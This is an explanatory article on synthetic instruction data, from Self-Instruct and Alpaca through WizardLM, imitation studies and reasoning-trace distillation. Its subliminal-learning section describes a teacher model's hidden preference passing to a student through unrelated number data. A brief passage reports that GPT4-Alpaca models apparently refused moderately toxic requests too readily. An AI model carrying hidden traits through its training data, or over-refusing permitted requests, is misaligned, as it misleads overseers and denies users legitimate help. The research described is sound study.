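# How Self-Instruct shaped Stanford Alpaca and later synthetic instruction data

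## The Self-Instruct method and what Alpaca changed

Self-Instruct is a method for teaching a language model to follow instructions by training it on tasks and answers it has written itself. Seven researchers, four of them at the University of Washington, published it in December 2022. In March 2023, a Stanford group reused its starting examples and much of its procedure to build Alpaca, a small instruction-following model, but had a stronger model from OpenAI write the data. Both projects used synthetic data, meaning training examples written by a model, and many later datasets follow Alpaca's pattern.

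A base model is trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Asked for a cover letter, it may write one, or it may write more requests like it. Instruction tuning trains the model further on instructions paired with good responses, so that it learns to answer requests. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, is a base model with 175 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). OpenAI's text-davinci-001, -002 and -003 are successive instruction-following models derived from it.

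Before Self-Instruct, people wrote most of the instructions used for instruction tuning. Yizhong Wang, the first author of Self-Instruct, had earlier led work on Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of 1,616 language-processing tasks. Building it took 88 contributors and several rounds of peer review and crowdworkers' feedback, as Wang recounts in *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (2025). OpenAI trained its models on private user data and human annotations, which it did not release.

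In *SELF-INSTRUCT*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) complained that human-written data is expensive and that it is narrow, because people who write tasks for research mostly write the popular ones. They also guessed at why a model might need less human help. Human feedback might teach a model things it failed to learn from its original training text, or the model might already have learned a good deal about instructions and need only a little help to apply it. They thought the second explanation was more likely, particularly for large models, and in that case the model could provide the help itself.

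### The pipeline

A task consists of an instruction *I* and one or more instances, each of them an input *X* with an output *Y*. The goal of training is a model *M* such that *M*(*I*, *X*) = *Y*. The input may be empty, because some details can go in either the instruction or the input. For example, "Write an essay about school safety" needs no input, while "write an essay about the following topic" takes "school safety" as its input.

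The process starts with a pool of 175 seed tasks that the researchers and their labmates wrote, each with one instance. In each round, the program draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by humans and two written by the model in earlier rounds, and numbers them under the heading "Come up with a series of tasks". The list ends at "Task 9:", and GPT-3 continues it with up to seven new instructions before the program cuts it off at Task 16. Every stage of the pipeline presents its job as text to complete, because a base model can extend a pattern but cannot reliably follow a request.

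One instruction that GPT-3 wrote was "Give me a quote from a famous person on this topic." GPT-3 next labels the instruction as a classification task (one with a small fixed set of possible answers) or not, by completing a prompt that shows 12 classification instructions and 19 others, each with the correct label. The quotation request is not a classification task, so the pipeline uses the "input-first" method, in which GPT-3 is given worked examples from other tasks and writes an input, then the output. The input was the topic "The importance of being honest", and the output was "Honesty is the first chapter in the book of wisdom", attributed to Thomas Jefferson, though no step in the pipeline checks the attribution.

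The input-first order skews classification tasks toward one label. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences. Wang and colleagues therefore had the model write the possible labels first and then an input to fit each one, which they called the "output-first" approach. For an instruction about whether a text is for or against abortion, GPT-3 first wrote the label "Pro-abortion" and then a sentence defending a woman's right to choose.

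Self-Instruct then filters the quotation request, adding it to the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there is below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures the overlap of two texts by their longest common subsequence, which is the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the texts have *m* and *n* words and the subsequence has *L*, the usual balanced form of the score is 2*L*/(*m* + *n*).

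Suppose GPT-3 later writes the same request with "scientist" in place of "person". Ten of the eleven words still match, so the score is 20/22, or 0.91, and the filter rejects the new version. "Find a famous quote about honesty" shares only two words in order with the original and scores 4/17, or 0.24. It would pass, although it asks for nearly the same thing, because the filter compares only wording.

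The program also discards instructions that contain words such as "image" or "graph", since a text model usually cannot handle such content. It drops duplicate instances, instances that give different outputs for the same input, outputs that repeat the input, and instructions that are too long or too short. Whatever remains joins the pool and can serve as an example in later rounds.

Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the same GPT-3 on the results, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service and two passes over the data. The instruction and input together formed the prompt, and the model learned to produce the output. In the quotation example, the prompt was the request and the topic of honesty, and the output was the line from Jefferson. The researchers varied the layout, for instance by including or omitting the word "Task:" at the front, so that the model would not depend on one format. Generating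 the data cost about $600 and the fine-tuning $338.

### What GPT-3 wrote

The run produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances. About a fifth of the instructions were classification tasks. The texts were short, averaging 15.9 words per instruction and 18.9 per output. To measure variety, Wang and colleagues parsed the instructions for their main verb and its object. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, covered only 14% of the set.

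To assess quality, one author checked 200 randomly chosen instructions with one instance each and judged that 92% described a valid task, 79% had a suitable input and 58% had an acceptable output. Only 54% met all three criteria. In their code notes, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, the developers accordingly say that 46% of the data points may have problems. In one failure, GPT-3 answered the question "What is your salary?" with a fragment of Python code. In another, it responded to an instruction saying that the house was on fire by suggesting fetching a pan from the kitchen and filling it at the tap.

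The estimate is rough because it rests on one rater and 200 items, with a sampling error of about seven points either way, but the data was clearly noisy. Wang and colleagues argued that it was still useful because most of the faulty examples were partly right or at least had the correct format. A model could learn the form of an answer from them even when the answer was wrong.

### How well the trained model did

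The first test used 119 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions that the model had not trained on, with 100 instances each and no worked examples in the prompt. The score was ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, multiplied by 100. GPT-3 scored 6.8 before the training and 39.9 after, against 40.8 for text-davinci-001. The "33%" improvement in the paper's abstract is this 33.1-point difference.

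Untuned GPT-3 produced irrelevant and repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point, and the researchers set no special stopping rule for it. T5-LM, a base model with 11 billion parameters, scored 25.7 on the same tasks without instruction tuning. A good part of GPT-3's gain therefore probably came from learning to give an answer and then stop, which is a real improvement but different from learning to do the tasks.

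Human-written data for the same kind of task still worked better. GPT-3 reached 49.5 after training on the Super-NaturalInstructions training set, and 51.6 after training on both that set and the Self-Instruct data. It reached 37.9 after training on PromptSource, the human-written collection used to train T0, an earlier model.

Most of those tasks came from research and leaned towards classification, so some of the authors wrote a second test of 252 instructions closer to what users want, such as emails, social media posts, small programs and entertainment. The people who wrote the instructions graded the answers without knowing which model produced them. They gave an A to a satisfying answer, a B to an acceptable one with minor flaws, a C to a relevant one with significant errors, and a D to an irrelevant or invalid one. Wang gives the counts in the 2025 dissertation.

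| Model | Rated A | Rated B | Acceptable (A + B) | Share of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, untuned | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4% |
| GPT-3 + PromptSource (T0) data | 44 | 31 | 75 | 29.8% |
| GPT-3 + Super-NaturalInstructions | 74 | 30 | 104 | 41.3% |
| GPT-3 + Self-Instruct + Super-NaturalInstructions | 83 | 54 | 137 | 54.4% |
| GPT-3 + Self-Instruct | 112 | 49 | 161 | 63.9% |
| text-davinci-001 | 128 | 45 | 173 | 68.7% |
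| text-davinci-002 | 168 | 40 | 208 | 82.5% |
| text-davinci-003 | 192 | 30 | 222 | 88.1% |

The abstract's "5% gap" to text-davinci-001 is the difference between 161 and 173 acceptable answers, or 4.8 percentage points. The gap to text-davinci-003 is 61 answers, or 24 points. Wang and colleagues chose text-davinci-001, the oldest of the three OpenAI models, for their headline comparison because its training was the most like theirs. Both used supervised learning from demonstrations, while the newer models used more data or other algorithms. That is a fair reason, but it means the headline compares their model with one that OpenAI had already improved on twice.

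The human-written research data had helped a lot on the first test, but the table shows that adding it to the Self-Instruct data lowered the count on this one from 161 to 137. How much a dataset helps depends heavily on how closely the test resembles it. This applies to Self-Instruct too, since members of one team wrote both the seed tasks and the 252 test instructions and may have preferred similar kinds of tasks. The graders' consistency was moderate, with an agreement score (kappa) of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

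Wang and colleagues then tested how much the quantity of data mattered by training GPT-3 on subsets of different sizes and measuring the share of answers that earned an A. Training on only the 175 human-written seed tasks gave 31.0%, slightly more than the 29.4% (74 answers) from training on 50,000 Super-NaturalInstructions examples. Adding machine-written instructions raised the share to 36.9%, then 43.7%, and finally 44.4% with all 52,000, a total gain of 13 points. The gains nearly stopped after about 16,000 instructions.

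In a last experiment, the researchers kept the instructions and inputs GPT-3 had written, had text-davinci-003 write new outputs for all of them, and trained GPT-3 on the result. The share of A ratings rose from 44.4% to 54.4%, above text-davinci-001's 50.8% but below text-davinci-003's 76.2%.

The experiment with text-davinci-003 appears in the paper's May 2023 revision, two months after Alpaca's release, but not in the December 2022 version. The dates therefore do not support the idea that Alpaca was modeled on it. In the December version, Wang and colleagues only conjectured that human annotators or a reward model (a second model trained to score answers) could improve the data.

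### Alpaca's recipe

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues announced Alpaca on 13 March 2023. They wanted an instruction-following model that a university could afford to build and study, which they thought required a strong base model and good instruction data. Meta had just released LLaMA, a family of base models, to researchers, which met the first need. For the data, the Alpaca team adapted the Self-Instruct pipeline. In their notes on the changes, they thank Wang for explaining how it worked.

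| | Self-Instruct | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Seed tasks | 175 | the same 175 |
| Model that wrote the data | GPT-3 (base model) | text-davinci-003 |
| Model trained on the data | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters |
| Prompt for new tasks | a list to continue | explicit requirements, with seed tasks as examples |
| New instructions per request | up to 7 | 20 |
| Classification tasks | separate, output-first route | no separate route |
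| Instances per instruction | about 1.6 on average after filtering | 1 |
| Instructions | 52,445 | about 52,000 |
| Cost of the data | about $600 | under $500 |
| Cost of training | $338 | under $100 |

Most of these changes follow from using a different model to generate the data. Text-davinci-003 could already follow instructions, so the Stanford group could tell it what sort of tasks they wanted, whereas Wang and colleagues had to phrase the request as an unfinished list. Asking for twenty instructions at a time saved money. Dropping the classification check saved a step, though the group gave no figures on whether the skew towards one label came back. They reported that their data looked much more diverse than the Self-Instruct data, based on a plot of verbs and objects. Training took three hours on eight A100 processors. The group released Alpaca for research only, partly because of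 OpenAI's terms of use.

In Self-Instruct, the same model wrote the data and learned from it. Alpaca instead used distillation, training a student model, LLaMA, on the outputs of a stronger teacher, text-davinci-003. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), which presents a method that has the base model write its own instructions, likewise refers to Alpaca's "distilled output" from text-davinci-003.

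Wang makes the same distinction in the dissertation when discussing Unnatural Instructions, a dataset by Or Honovich and colleagues from the same month as Self-Instruct. Honovich's group generated the data with text-davinci-002, which Wang calls distilling knowledge from a model that was already instruction-tuned. Wang acknowledges that Self-Instruct is also distillation in a loose sense, with one model as both source and target.

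Self-Instruct generated its data from 175 human-written seed tasks, using a base model that had never been trained on an instruction dataset. Alpaca started from the same seed tasks but used text-davinci-003, which already reflected the work of OpenAI's annotators and users. Good results from Alpaca are therefore poor evidence that models can learn to follow instructions without human annotation, but better evidence that others can get the benefit of that annotation for a few hundred dollars.

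Distillation also avoids a limit of the original method. Wang and colleagues suspected that Self-Instruct would work best on very large models, since a weak model generates less useful training data. They also worried that training a model on its own output would amplify its biases and improve it mostly at tasks already common in its pretraining text. A student model with a strong teacher does not have to be large, and LLaMA 7B had one twenty-fifth of GPT-3's parameters. However, the student may pick up the teacher's biases.

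### How good Alpaca was

The evidence in the announcement was a single blind comparison. For inputs from the Self-Instruct test set, the five student authors picked the better of two answers, one from Alpaca and one from text-davinci-003. Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. Taori and colleagues wrote that the result surprised them, given the model's small size and the modest amount of data.

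Hiding the models' names was the right precaution, but the judges had built one of the two systems. The wins total 179, while the test set has 252 instructions, and it is unclear from the announcement whether the rest were ties or the judges used only part of the set. Even with perfect judges, 179 comparisons leave a margin of error of about seven percentage points around an even split, so the test could have missed a moderate advantage for either model. It also included no follow-up questions. Taori and colleagues conceded that the test might be limited in scale and diversity.

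The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the teacher, because Alpaca differed from the Self-Instruct model in its base model, instructions and answers. The later experiment by Wang and colleagues changed only the answers and found a gain of ten points.

The Stanford group found that Alpaca's answers were generally well written and typically shorter than ChatGPT's, and they attributed this brevity to text-davinci-003. They also found that Alpaca often stated falsehoods, and that this seemed to be a common failure "even compared to text-davinci-003". Asked for the capital of Tanzania, for example, it named Dar es Salaam, the country's largest city, instead of Dodoma. If Alpaca was in fact less accurate than text-davinci-003, the five judges' side-by-side comparisons, which ended in a near-tie, did not show it.

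## Later datasets and what a model learns from a stronger one

In *Building the Data Foundation for Open and Sustainable AI Development*, Wang describes two lines of research that Self-Instruct inspired. In one, researchers train smaller models on data from the strongest ones, as the Alpaca group did. In the other, which is closer to the original method, developers have a leading model improve itself without access to any other model. Wang invented Self-Instruct, so this account is not independent, but it fits the history of the public datasets, several of which came from OpenAI's models. Those datasets set off a dispute about whether a student model acquires its teacher's abilities or only its style.

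### Unnatural Instructions

*Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) appeared in the same month as Self-Instruct, and Wang and colleagues describe the two projects as having run in parallel. The dataset is often mistakenly counted among Self-Instruct's descendants.

Honovich's group took 15 seed examples from Super-NaturalInstructions and divided them into five sets of three. Each prompt showed text-davinci-002 one set, giving each example's instruction, input and any constraints on the answer (such as "True" or "False"), and the model wrote a fourth example in the same form. It sampled freely for variety. It then wrote the output in a separate step, always choosing the most likely next word, because accuracy mattered more there. This produced 68,478 core examples. A language model then rephrased the instructions in looser language, usually twice each. One example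 in the prompt for this step turns a request to summarize an article into a remark that a college roommate had asked what the article meant. The paraphrases brought the total to 240,670.

Honovich and colleagues checked 200 core examples and judged 113 of them (56.5%) correct, close to the 54% in the Self-Instruct audit. Of the rest, 43 had a wrong output, 35 had an input that did not fit the task and 9 had an incomprehensible instruction. In one faulty example, the instruction described the input as a list of countries and capitals, but the input was only a clue about a capital city on two continents. The answer was "Istanbul, Turkey", although Istanbul is not Turkey's capital. The researchers argue that such an example is still informative, since Istanbul does lie on two continents.

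To test the data, they trained one copy of T5-LM on 64,000 generated examples and another, with the same settings, on 64,000 human-written examples from Super-NaturalInstructions. The other three tests in the table are tasks held out from T0's training; BIG-bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks; and LMentry, which covers elementary language skills.

| Training data | Super-NaturalInstructions | T0 held-out tasks | BIG-bench Hard (original format) | LMentry |
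|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.2 | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| 64,000 human-written | 54.0 | 44.0 | 10.2 | 34.6 |
| 64,000 generated | 51.9 | 45.7 | 16.0 | 42.0 |
| 240,670 generated, with paraphrases | 49.3 | 49.0 | 28.1 | 50.7 |

The human-written data gave the best result only on the test drawn from the same collection. The paraphrases helped on the other three tests, probably because they made the student less dependent on one format. On a question-and-answer version of BIG-bench Hard, all three kinds of training gave scores between 29 and 30. The group estimated that a core example cost two cents to generate, compared with at least 50 cents for human annotation.

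A smaller experiment varied which model wrote each part of the training data. With 2,000 examples, the student scored 48.7 on a validation set when text-davinci-002 wrote everything, 44.2 when untuned GPT-3 wrote the instructions and inputs, and 4.1 when GPT-3 wrote the outputs as well. GPT-3's outputs often began with the right answer but continued past it. GPT-3 wrote usable outputs in Self-Instruct, probably because its prompt included completed examples from other tasks, while Honovich's output prompt contained only the new task. A base model could therefore invent tasks nearly as well as the instruction-tuned teacher, but it needed more help to answer them.

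### Evol-Instruct and WizardLM

Most of Alpaca's instructions were easy. A team from Microsoft and Peking University devised Evol-Instruct, in which a model rewrites existing instructions to make them harder. According to *WizardLM* (2023), the team started from Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, so the resulting data descends directly from Self-Instruct.

In each round, the program sends each instruction to ChatGPT with one of six prompts, picked at random. Five of the prompts call for a slightly harder version, made by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, requiring more reasoning steps, or adding complicated input such as code or a database table. The sixth calls for a new instruction of similar difficulty, in the same domain but rarer. A harder version should add no more than 10 to 20 words, because the team thought that filling the dataset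 with extremely complex instructions would hurt the student's ability to generalize.

In an invented example, the starting instruction is "Suggest a dinner recipe." In the first round, the program randomly picks the prompt for adding a constraint, and ChatGPT writes "Suggest a dinner recipe for four people that takes under 30 minutes and uses no dairy." In the second round, it picks the prompt for more reasoning, and ChatGPT adds "and work out step by step whether it costs less than five dollars per person." If the program had picked the prompt for new instructions at the start, ChatGPT might have written "Suggest a breakfast for an astronaut."

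ChatGPT also answers each new instruction, and the program rejects a rewrite in four cases:

- ChatGPT judges the new instruction equivalent to the old one, as it might with "Suggest a recipe for dinner."
- The answer contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, which often means that ChatGPT could not cope.
- The answer consists only of punctuation and very common words.
- The new instruction copies phrases such as "rewritten prompt" from the prompt that produced it.

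After a failure, the old instruction goes back into the pool for another attempt in the next round. Four rounds produced about 250,000 instructions. The team trained LLaMA 7B on a sample of 70,000 and called the result WizardLM. They chose that number to match Vicuna, another LLaMA model, which was trained on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online.

Ten annotators ranked answers from WizardLM, Vicuna, Alpaca and ChatGPT without knowing which model had written them. WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 points higher than Vicuna's on the WizardLM team's own test of 218 instructions, and 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's test, or about three of its 80 questions. Both models were trained on ChatGPT's answers, so the comparison is mainly between their instructions. The results favor WizardLM's machine-written instructions, at least on its own team's test.

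WizardLM won 28.0% of comparisons against ChatGPT and lost 40.8%. On the hardest instructions, the annotators preferred WizardLM by 42.9% to 35.0%, but GPT-4, also used as a judge, preferred ChatGPT on hard instructions. The team attributed the disagreement partly to the annotators' preference for tidy formatting. GPT-4 rated WizardLM at 78% of ChatGPT's performance on average and above 90% on 17 of 29 skills, with clear weaknesses in code, mathematics and reasoning.

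### The dispute over imitation

The argument for distillation is that it improves a model broadly and inexpensively, as it did for Alpaca. Vicuna's developers estimated that their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. By spring 2023, many people in the technology industry had begun to think that closed models would soon lose their advantage.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. The group at the University of California, Berkeley, collected about 50,000 conversations with ChatGPT from the site ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research corpus and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. They trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of imitation data. On 255 prompts, 71 crowdworkers compared the trained models'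 answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best trained model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

Results on standard benchmarks were very different. The group tested the models on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and Natural Questions (short factual questions). Adding imitation data left scores on all three flat or lowered them, while using a larger base model raised them.

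The group also tried a narrower kind of imitation. Much as in Self-Instruct, they started from ten question-and-answer pairs and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more in the style of Natural Questions. They then trained LLaMA on those. ChatGPT scored 31 on Natural Questions, and the LLaMA models trained on its output scored as follows:

| Student | No imitation data | Broad ChatGPT data | Data in the style of the test |
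|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The targeted data closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and nearly two-thirds for the larger. These figures probably exaggerate the difference in knowledge, because the test requires an exact match with the reference answer. A model trained to reply in paragraphs can lose points even when its reply contains the right fact, and the 6,000 short answers teach the expected format as well as facts. Gudibande and colleagues also suspected that conversational training conflicted with the benchmarks. Even so, there was no sign that the broad data added knowledge.

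The raters were impressed because the students had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untrained LLaMA did the same 13% of the time, and the student with the most data did so 81% of the time. Two separate answers from ChatGPT matched in this way 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 57% to 98%. When the best student was asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, it gave an overview, a neat list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its account was completely wrong. Crowdworkers without expertise or much time can easily miss such errors. They also could not notice weak programming, because the researchers had removed coding prompts that crowdworkers could not reliably review.

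Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use them. Their imitation data was roughly a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data. They also warned that training a student model on answers beyond its knowledge may teach it to guess. They did not dispute that imitation improved instruction following, and they found that student models became less toxic by copying ChatGPT's refusals. For a developer with a strong base model, they considered imitation a good way to avoid paying for annotation.

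### Distilling reasoning traces

Since 2025, distillation has produced large gains in mathematics and programming, where the Berkeley group had found almost none. The newer datasets contain reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its final answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train its R1 model to produce long traces, rewarding it for correct answers to problems in mathematics, code and similar fields. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company then collected about 600,000 traces with correct answers, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on the combined data, without applying reinforcement learning to them.

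On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, the 7-billion-parameter student model scored 55.5%. R1 scored 79.8%, and GPT-4o, a much larger general model from OpenAI, scored 9.3%. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the student models outperformed the original instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

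DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model scored 72.6% when it was fine-tuned on R1's data instead. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the scores were 40.2% and 57.2%, respectively.

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), an academic project, provides a clearer comparison of one student before and after training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1.2 million examples with traces by QwQ-32B, another reasoning model. The student's score rose from 8.0% to 53.3% on AIME 2025 and from 16.3% to 51.7% on recent LiveCodeBench problems. The researchers had not used either test while designing the dataset. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard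 test across many fields, the score fell from 12.7% to 10.2%. Scores that low are not far from guessing, so they are little evidence of what the student knows.

The 2023 and 2025 experiments used very different data. The Berkeley group had fewer than 90,000 chat examples on whatever users asked. The reasoning datasets are many times larger and concentrate on problems with checkable answers. A trace also demonstrates a procedure that a student can apply to new problems, while a chat answer that states a fact may teach only that fact. An experiment with web agents, models that carry out tasks on websites, supports this explanation. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), removing the teacher's reasoning from the training data cut the student's success rate from 41.5% to 33.6%. Cutting off each passage of reasoning partway lowered it more, to 31.0%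 and 26.8%, perhaps because the student learned to stop mid-thought.

The student models also started out stronger. DeepSeek's two smallest were built from Qwen models specialized in mathematics. Its 8-billion-parameter Llama student scored 50.4% on AIME 2024 without that specialization, but it came from a newer, better generation than the 2023 LLaMA. None of these experiments trained the old LLaMA on the new traces, so the results don't separate the effect of the data from that of the better starting models.

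The tasks also differ. The reasoning datasets resemble the tests on which their student models improved, and Gudibande's group had already found that targeted imitation works far better than broad imitation. DeepSeek reported results for its distilled models in mathematics, science and programming, but none on short factual questions. The newer evidence therefore overturns the pessimism of 2023 about coding and problem solving, at least for targeted data and good base models, but leaves the finding about factual knowledge largely untested.

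Neither a teacher's size nor its test scores reliably predicted how much a student would improve. Guha and colleagues found QwQ-32B a better teacher than R1, although QwQ-32B scored lower on the relevant tests. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports that pairing R1 with a student of only 3 billion parameters often gave weak results, and that traces from an unfamiliar model family often worked less well. These results support a narrower claim than an earlier remark by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that people could now use samples from R1 to turn "any other model" into a reasoner (quoted in Willison, 2025).

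Correct answers do not guarantee useful traces either. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the typical dataset as mathematics or coding problems with validated traces. Guha and colleagues, however, tried many ways of filtering out bad answers, and none significantly improved the student model. Self-Instruct's data had also been useful despite its noise.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes measuring the fit between a trace and a student directly, by revealing part of a correct solution to the student and counting how often the student can finish the problem from there. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) instead refines the student's own traces before training on them. On questions that require combining several facts, this worked better for four students from two model families than training on answers alone or on the unrefined traces.

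The choice of teacher also matters outside mathematics. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained a student with 0.6 billion parameters to write summaries, using either a reasoning model or another model of the same size as the teacher. The student improved by 18.7 points on a quality checklist with the reasoning model, but by only 0.6 points with the other teacher, which is indistinguishable from zero. The reasoning model's own summaries were also better by about 20 points, so the benefit may have come from better examples rather than from reasoning.

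### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits that do not appear in its training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded outputs that contained anything but numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student then named cats as its favorite animal more often than it had before training. The researchers called this subliminal learning and observed it only when teacher and student started from the same underlying model. That condition holds for self-generated data, as in Self-Instruct, but not for Alpaca, whose teacher and student came from different companies.

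Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is also fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it keeps the model's original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. A setting called rank determines the addition's capacity. With a Qwen model and a teacher with a preference for wolves, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but was only 1.0% at rank 2 and 22.0% at rank 256. When the researchers fine-tuned all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared.

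It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The students had trained with Qwen's default prompt, and when Nief and colleagues left it out of the test, the rank-32 figure dropped from 50.4% to 12.9%. They found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. Cloud's group had reliably produced the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service works, so it is unclear whether the same explanation applies there.

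## Whether generated data can replace human annotation

Synthetic data costs far less than human annotation, but opinions differ on how much annotation it can replace. Some think it can replace most of it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls machine-generated data a cost-efficient alternative to human labor for expanding and diversifying training sets. Others object that people have to correct the data's errors and lack of variety. In a later research statement, Wang says synthetic data is becoming more important as models improve but is prone to errors and biases, and calls combining it with human annotation "the right way to use human expert annotations in the future".

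### One base model, twelve datasets

In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B on each of twelve instruction datasets and on two mixtures. The first combined four human-written collections. The second added three datasets with answers from OpenAI's models, and training on it produced a family of models called Tülu.

Five of their tests have fixed answers: MMLU, school mathematics, BIG-bench Hard, reading questions in eleven languages, and programming. In the sixth, AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 open-ended instructions with those of text-davinci-003. A separate test, ToxiGen, measures how often a model writes toxic text when prompted to.

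| Training data | Who wrote the answers | Average of five fixed-answer tests | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | Average of all six | Toxic outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.6 | – | – | 82.6 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 25.2 | 5.0 | 21.8 | 89.3 |
| Unnatural Instructions | text-davinci-002 | 30.6 | 8.4 | 26.9 | 55.7 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 30.4 | 21.9 | 29.0 | 58.1 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 32.5 | 63.1 | 37.6 | 1.2 |
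| ShareGPT | various models | 36.3 | 70.5 | 42.0 | 2.5 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | people | 24.3 | 4.2 | 20.9 | 77.3 |
| Human mixture | people | 40.1 | 35.0 | 39.2 | 76.9 |
| Human + GPT mixture | people and models | 42.9 | 56.5 | 45.2 | 0.1 |

Most of GPT4-Alpaca's much higher six-test average than Alpaca's comes from its judged win rate on AlpacaEval. GPT4-Alpaca scored 46.9, 16.5, 38.8, 23.5 and 36.6 on the five fixed-answer tests, an average of 32.5. Including its win rate of 63.1 raises the average to 37.6. LLaMA without instruction tuning has no win rate because it was not tested on AlpacaEval, but it averages 33.6 on the other five tests. On that five-test average, all four fully synthetic datasets in the table left LLaMA slightly or considerably worse than no instruction tuning.

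Wang and colleagues suspected that training on these datasets made the model lose some of its earlier abilities, since few of them contained worked solutions or text in languages other than English. They attributed the particularly poor results of the Self-Instruct data to its being generated by a weaker model, the GPT-3 base model.

The win rates GPT-4 gave the 13B models correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in their answers. GPT4-Alpaca's training answers average 162 tokens, compared with 65 for Alpaca's. Longer answers can be more helpful, and the researchers doubted that length alone explained GPT-4's preferences. But GPT-4 and human raters sometimes disagreed. GPT-4 gave the 7B Tülu model a higher win rate than a 65B model trained on the human mixture (48.6% to 43.4%), while 18 expert raters found the larger model's answers acceptable more often (72.3% to 68.7%).

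Excluding the judged column, the human mixture beats every synthetic dataset in the table and ShareGPT, whose prompts came from people. Human authorship doesn't guarantee a high score, however, since Super-NaturalInstructions scored below even Self-Instruct. Adding the GPT data to the human mixture raised the five-test average by 2.9 points. About three-quarters of that gain came from programming, which one of the added datasets targets. At 65B, the expert raters preferred the model with the GPT data in 50.0% of comparisons and the human-only model in 20.1%. These results are good evidence for combining the two kinds of data, although the mixtures also differ in size and subject matter.

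The 21.9% win rate of the Alpaca data is far below the near-tie with text-davinci-003 that the Stanford group first reported. The model here is larger than the original Alpaca, but size cannot explain the drop, because a 7B model trained on the same data won 21.4%. The judge, the instructions and the training setup also differed. The judge's apparent bias toward long answers is a weaker explanation than usual, since Alpaca learned its style from text-davinci-003. At the least, the original near-tie does not hold up under a different test.

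The synthetic datasets had opposite effects on toxicity. Training on Self-Instruct data raised the share of toxic outputs from 82.6% to 89.3%, perhaps because a model that follows requests better also follows harmful ones. Training on GPT4-Alpaca lowered it to 1.2%, below GPT-4's 10.6%. Wang and colleagues suspected that the GPT4-Alpaca models had learned to refuse too readily and turned down anything moderately toxic. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, GPT4-Alpaca scored 56.7, the human mixture 32.1 and Self-Instruct 22.4.

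### What a few human examples add

Later experiments separated the source of the instructions from the source of the answers. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) took about 450,000 requests that people had typed to chatbots and had open models answer them. They compared the result with Magpie, a collection made without seed tasks by giving an instruction-tuned model only the formatting that precedes a user's message and having it generate the message.

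Three of four base models scored higher when trained on the human-written instructions, with GPT-4 grading on a ten-point scale. With answers from the same Llama model and 49,052 examples in each dataset, the scores were 6.20 for human instructions and 5.61 for generated ones. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the instructions alone, but they had selected their 49,052 examples as the best-rated from a pool nine times as large, so selection may explain part of it. The fourth base model did better with Magpie, which contains conversations of several turns, while Ma and colleagues' dataset contains single exchanges.

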